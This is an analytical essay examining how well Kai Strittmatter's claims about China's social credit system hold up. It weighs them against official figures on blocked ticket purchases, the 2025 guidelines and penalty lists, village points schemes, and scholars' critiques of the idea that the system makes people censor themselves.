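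People must also know about social credit for it to produce the internalised control he describes. Daum wrote in 2019 that most citizens were "totally unaware" of even the best-known points schemes. Ohlberg and colleagues had found fewer than 2,000 mentions of the social credit system on Chinese blogs and forums in the first half of 2017. They concluded that many users had yet to grasp what it was, though they allowed that censorship might partly explain the low number. People may still censor themselves because of the police and the internet censors, whom Strittmatter also blames, but then social credit explains less of their obedience than he suggests.

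Not all academic readers of the book have shared Daum's concerns. Thorben Pelzer, who reviewed the 2020 German edition for the journal *Comparativ*, calls Strittmatter an outstanding expert on recent Chinese politics and society, and recommends the book to both China scholars and general readers. He thinks Strittmatter goes too far in reviving the old theory of totalitarianism and in using words associated with the Nazis, such as "Gleichschaltung" (forced conformity) and "Blitzkrieg". He also dislikes the suggestion that Chinese tradition anticipated Xi's rule. But he does not object to the treatment of social credit. He credits Strittmatter with explaining "the automated collection of data" for building social credit systems, although Daum and Creemers say these systems largely lack automation.

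Others simplified the book's account. According to the publisher's description, "each citizen is given a score". This was not true of China in 2018, and Strittmatter himself, when interviewers asked, presented it as a plan still under trial. In *Weltmacht und Menetekel*, a review for the German foreign policy journal *Internationale Politik*, Martin (2019) writes that a "social credit rating system" makes jobs, loans and even train journeys depend on good behaviour. Failing to visit relatives or making a disrespectful remark in a chat can count against a person, Martin writes, and their friends risk losing points as well. Strittmatter had described the effect of friends' ratings in Sesame Credit and in Rongcheng, but Martin mentions neither and writes of China as a whole that "only those who are obedient may consume".

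## How Strittmatter's claims hold up, and how he has qualified them

### Is there one national score?

In his preface, Strittmatter described a system intended to record every action and transaction from 2020. By late 2019 he was more cautious, telling getAbstract that it was unclear "whether there will be a nationwide uniform model at all". Newspapers were often more definite. In February 2019, the South China Morning Post's *China’s social credit system shows its teeth, banning millions from taking flights* said the system was expected to give each of China's 1.4 billion citizens a personal score. Later that year, the newspaper's *China’s credit system stops the sale of over 26 million plane and train tickets* said that all citizens "are rated in four main areas". Those areas closely match the headings under which the State Council grouped its measures in the 2014 plan, but the plan does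 not rate citizens under them.

Some cities did score their residents. Caixin Global's *Social Credit Scores as an ‘Everything Bucket’* (2019) describes "Osmanthus scores" in Suzhou, which rose with blood donations and volunteering and fell with loan defaults, crimes and traffic offences. A score could make it easier or harder to get a bank loan or use some public services. Chinese critics were already complaining that local authorities had stretched "credit" far beyond a person's finances.

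The central government did not turn these pilots into a national score for individuals. Its current policy is in guidelines that the Party and State Council general offices issued in March 2025. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer (2025) published them with a translation and commentary in *Opinions of the General Office of the CPC Central Committee*. Under them, local governments and departments may still evaluate individuals and use the results as a reference when rewarding the trustworthy. The guidelines do not provide for penalising people with low ratings, and they forbid evaluators to use private personal information or information unrelated to credit. They also call for a review of new credit policies before release, to prevent "generalization and abuse".

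In the same month the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, reissued the two directories that Daum had read in draft in 2021, one of recordable data and one of permitted penalties. The penalty list, *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）* (2025), sets out 14 kinds of measure, ranging from bans on entering an industry to closer inspection. Public bodies may not go beyond it to restrict anyone's rights unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document allows them to. The list also names around 40 blacklists, for offences as different as tax fraud, unpaid wages and draft evasion. According to the commission's accompanying notice, both directories are valid for two years.

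These texts largely support Daum's description of social credit as a way of enforcing other rules, but officials have not fully applied the principle that every penalty needs a legal basis. The March 2025 guidelines require any measure that reduces a person's rights to rest on a law or regulation. Yet the penalty list bars people on the court debtor list from heading a public institution or social organisation, citing only a policy document from the Party and State Council general offices. Provinces and cities can also add their own penalties through local regulations.

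A national law might settle such questions. The government published a draft for comment on 14 November 2022, and the law firm CMS reports no news of it since. In January 2026, NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page tracking the bill, still listed it as not enacted.

The unified rating that the State Council is now building is for companies. The State Council's General Office released the plan for it in spring 2026 (published in Backer, 2026, *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*). Officials have also made it easier to clear a bad record. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* describes "credit repair" measures, in effect since 1 April 2026, that let companies apply to have negative entries removed. The People's Bank of China offered individuals a one-off clearance of late payments from 2020 to 2025, provided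 that each was no more than 10,000 yuan and had been repaid by the end of March 2026. That offer covered the central bank's own loan records, not the court debtor list.

Strittmatter's worry about agencies pooling their information has more support in the new texts. The guidelines make the national credit platform a "general hub" for records from every field, to be shared by default, and require the planning agency to compile a complete record for each person or organization covered. Officials were still trying to connect the databases eleven years after the 2014 plan. In announcing the guidelines, the State Council of China cited the planning agency's admission that rules were still inconsistent and that departments shared too little information.

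Backer thinks observers could be forgiven for seeing a much larger ambition in the project's early years, when it seemed to aim for a system that would prod everyone towards an official ideal. In his view that experiment has since "fractured", largely because officials competed for control of the data, the algorithms and the punishments. If he is right, Strittmatter described a real ambition that the bureaucracy did not carry out.

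### Does a low score stop people travelling?

Strittmatter told GPB's listeners that in 2018 the system had banned more than 17 million people from flying. He told getAbstract that the system had blocked more than 20 million attempts to buy international plane tickets that year.

The first figure matches one that Guo Weimin, spokesman for China's national political advisory body, gave at a press conference in March 2019. *Social credit system needs strengthening and improvement* (Cui, 2019) reports Guo as saying that the authorities had stopped people with poor credit records from buying plane tickets 17.46 million times between October 2013 and December 2018. The figure therefore counts blocked purchases over more than five years, so one debtor who tried to book ten flights would add ten to it.

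Other official figures confirm that this is a running total. Legal Daily (2016) gave an early one. Later ones appeared in China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018), the South China Morning Post's report on ticket sales, and Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019).

| Total up to | Blocked purchases of plane tickets | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
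| 20 November 2016 | 5.34 million | Legal Daily |
| May 2018 | 11.22 million | China Daily |
| December 2018 | 17.46 million | Cui |
| Spring 2019 | 20.47 million | South China Morning Post |
| July 2019 | 27.3 million | Xinhua |

The total rose by about 12 million between November 2016 and the end of 2018, so the figure for 2018 alone cannot have been higher than that. The 17 million also cannot all have been different people, because the planning agency put the number of individuals classified as untrustworthy at 13.49 million at the end of March 2019.

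The closest official match for Strittmatter's second figure is the 20.47 million in the table, which covers plane tickets in general and is a total over several years.

News reports had made similar mistakes. WHYY's *China bars millions from travel for ‘social credit’ offenses*, from February 2019, correctly counted blocked purchases of plane tickets but wrongly dated all 17.5 million to "last year", and it reported the 5.5 million blocked train tickets as people. The German broadcaster DW reported in a Chinese-language headline that 20 million people had been barred from planes and trains because their credit scores were too low. That number may come from adding the plane and train totals. Strittmatter could have taken his figures from coverage like this, though he did not name a source in either interview.

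The more serious error is Strittmatter's claim that a low score puts people on the blacklist. The penalty list restricts flights, fast trains and luxury spending for people on the court debtor list and for those who run or control a company on that list, and it does not mention a score. A separate rule, which the National Development and Reform Commission issued with other agencies in 2018, bans passengers who smoke on board, storm a check-in counter, use a forged identity card or spread false terror alerts, but only after the police have penalised them or a prosecution has followed.

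Where a score was involved, blacklisting lowered it. Legal Daily reported in 2016 that the Supreme People's Court was working with Sesame Credit, which had lowered the scores of more than 550,000 blacklisted debtors. Strittmatter was therefore right to tell getAbstract that the list "communicates directly" with other systems, but he was wrong about the direction of the effect.

A recent case shows how the travel ban works and how a debtor can get round it. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a man surnamed Gu, from Chongchuan in Jiangsu province, who did not comply with a judgment. The court restricted his spending and froze his bank account. Gu linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to his WeChat account and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. He bought banned plane and high-speed rail tickets, went abroad 25 times, visited expensive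 massage parlours and gave money to video game streamers.

Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, a debtor who both hides assets and breaks a spending order can stay on the list for up to five years. Gu's evasion led to a criminal conviction, and the court never needed to know his score, his friends or his opinions. He also left the country repeatedly, although the penalty list allows the authorities to stop people at the border if they have not complied with a judgment.

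Such prosecutions are fairly rare. Cao reports that courts held 4,461 people criminally responsible for defying judgments in 2025. The number of people on the blacklist fell in both 2024 and 2025, which a court official took as a sign that enforcement was working. The decline may also reflect courts listing people more carefully, since they are supposed to apply the procedure strictly under the March 2025 guidelines.

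### Is it run by algorithms?

Strittmatter told getAbstract that Rongcheng evaluated every citizen "around the clock" and that algorithms programmed by the Party decided case by case what was good. But in part of Rongcheng, villagers kept the records by hand, according to Gan's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system*, a 2019 report for the South China Morning Post. Yang Qiuyun, 52, was one of ten "information gatherers" in the village of Jiakuang Majia. She walked round the village every day writing down what her neighbours had done for the community. Paper forms covered her cabinets, water dispenser and bed.

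One man got two points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop. Another got 30 for giving the village meeting room a television worth 3,000 yuan. At the rate for the hoop, 30 points would have taken 120 hours of work. Two villagers got ten points each for having a son serving in the army in Tibet. High scorers received rice, cooking oil, cash and praise on the notice boards.

The village scheme in Gan's report did not require artificial intelligence, and a collector on foot cannot watch anyone day and night. But the report supports another part of Strittmatter's account. Dong Jiangang, the neighbourhood Party secretary Strittmatter interviewed, had said the points worked because of notice boards and gossip, and the village scheme used the same kind of publicity. It also gave points to a soldier's parents, so it rewarded loyalty to the state as well as good manners.

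Strittmatter's claim that residents lost points for buying more alcohol than average is hard to reconcile with this way of working. Officials would need to know what everyone bought, and Brussee says the government's system has no link to shopping companies' data. In the interview, Strittmatter gave no source and moved straight on to Sesame Credit, which did judge people partly by their shopping, so he may have mixed up the two schemes. An evaluator who counted alcohol purchases today would probably break the March 2025 ban on using private information.

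Strittmatter's claims about petitioning and online criticism are more plausible. The claim about petitioners came from his hosts in Rongcheng, who supported the scheme and had little reason to invent an unflattering rule. Gan's examples do not include petitioners, but they come from a village's own welfare programme, so they are not evidence against Strittmatter's claim. As for online criticism, the national penalty list provides for a blacklist of people who seriously breach article 12(2) of the Cybersecurity Law. In the version the list cites, this clause forbids, among many other things, using the internet to incite subversion or to spread false information that disrupts social order. It is broad enough for officials to use against political speech. Szwajnoch found little interest in implementing the internet blacklist, but the 2025 guidelines again name the internet as a field for blacklisting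 and call for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and independent online publishers.

Computers play a larger role once someone is on a list. Xinhua reports that airlines and the railways block sales by checking identity-card and passport details. This is a simple check against a list of names the courts have already drawn up. Private companies could still introduce more elaborate data analysis, since the guidelines encourage online platforms to use their "big data resources" to reward trustworthy customers.

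### Does it make people police themselves?

The claim that matters most to Strittmatter, that people internalise control, has the least evidence. Most of the available figures cover debtors whom a court has already punished.

Those figures show some effect. By May 2018, according to China Daily, 2.46 million people had complied with court orders they had previously ignored, up from 580,000 at the end of 2016. The list had by then covered 10.59 million individuals and companies, so most of those listed had apparently still not complied. Sesame Credit's penalties had a smaller effect. Legal Daily reported that about 36,000 of the 550,000 debtors Sesame Credit marked down had paid, or about one in fifteen, including more than 7,000 who had been dodging payment for two or three years. Some debtors in both groups might have paid anyway. And a person who pays to be able to fly again is responding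 to a penalty, which is much more ordinary than censoring one's own thoughts.

Strittmatter's evidence from Rongcheng has a similar weakness. Director Huang, the official who told him that drivers had stopped running red lights, was proud of the scheme, and his account does not separate the effect of points from that of ordinary traffic policing. Residents may also do good deeds to earn rice and cooking oil without coming to believe that someone is always watching.

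Daum noted, as did Ohlberg and colleagues, that public awareness of social credit was low, which also counts against the claim. The court debtor list was probably better known, because the courts publicised it, but it encourages people to pay what they owe and gives them little reason to keep quiet about politics.

Cheung and Chen, who share much of Strittmatter's concern, support his view of what the state wants and might be able to do. But neither compliance figures nor government plans can show whether people have changed what they say or think. A direct test would compare what similar people inside and outside a points scheme were willing to say about politics, before and after it began. It would also have to separate the scheme's influence from that of the police and the internet censors. Such a test would be difficult to run because people who censor themselves may also do so when a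 researcher asks.

### What Strittmatter conceded

Strittmatter made his most important qualifications in December 2018, two months after the German edition came out. When Zwald asked what part social credit played in the Party's pursuit of perfect surveillance, he called it "only one piece in the puzzle". She asked if that meant its role was not decisive, and he answered, "Probably not." He said that it served several purposes, including an economic one, and that China might end up with a single system or a mixture of regional, state-run and private ones. He also said that the subject had been "very sexy" in Western media, and that he too had written about it extensively because it illustrated the Party's intentions so well.

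These remarks address much of the scholars' complaint that Western writers confuse social credit with all of China's surveillance or treat it as a single system. Critics who read only the preface and the publisher's description would miss these remarks.

He did not correct the details in the same way. On Fresh Air in January 2021, he said that the system was "not yet" nationwide, which answers the charge that he described a plan as if it were finished. But moments later he again attributed blacklisting to low scores. Better information was readily available to him by then. Literary Hub had introduced him in 2020 as a fellow at MERICS, which published its own study of the system in 2021.

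"Not yet" also implies that a nationwide system like the one he had seen in Rongcheng was coming. That was a reasonable guess in 2018, when the Party was holding the city up as a model. Since then the central government has told local officials to use personal ratings for rewards, and it has planned a unified rating only for companies.
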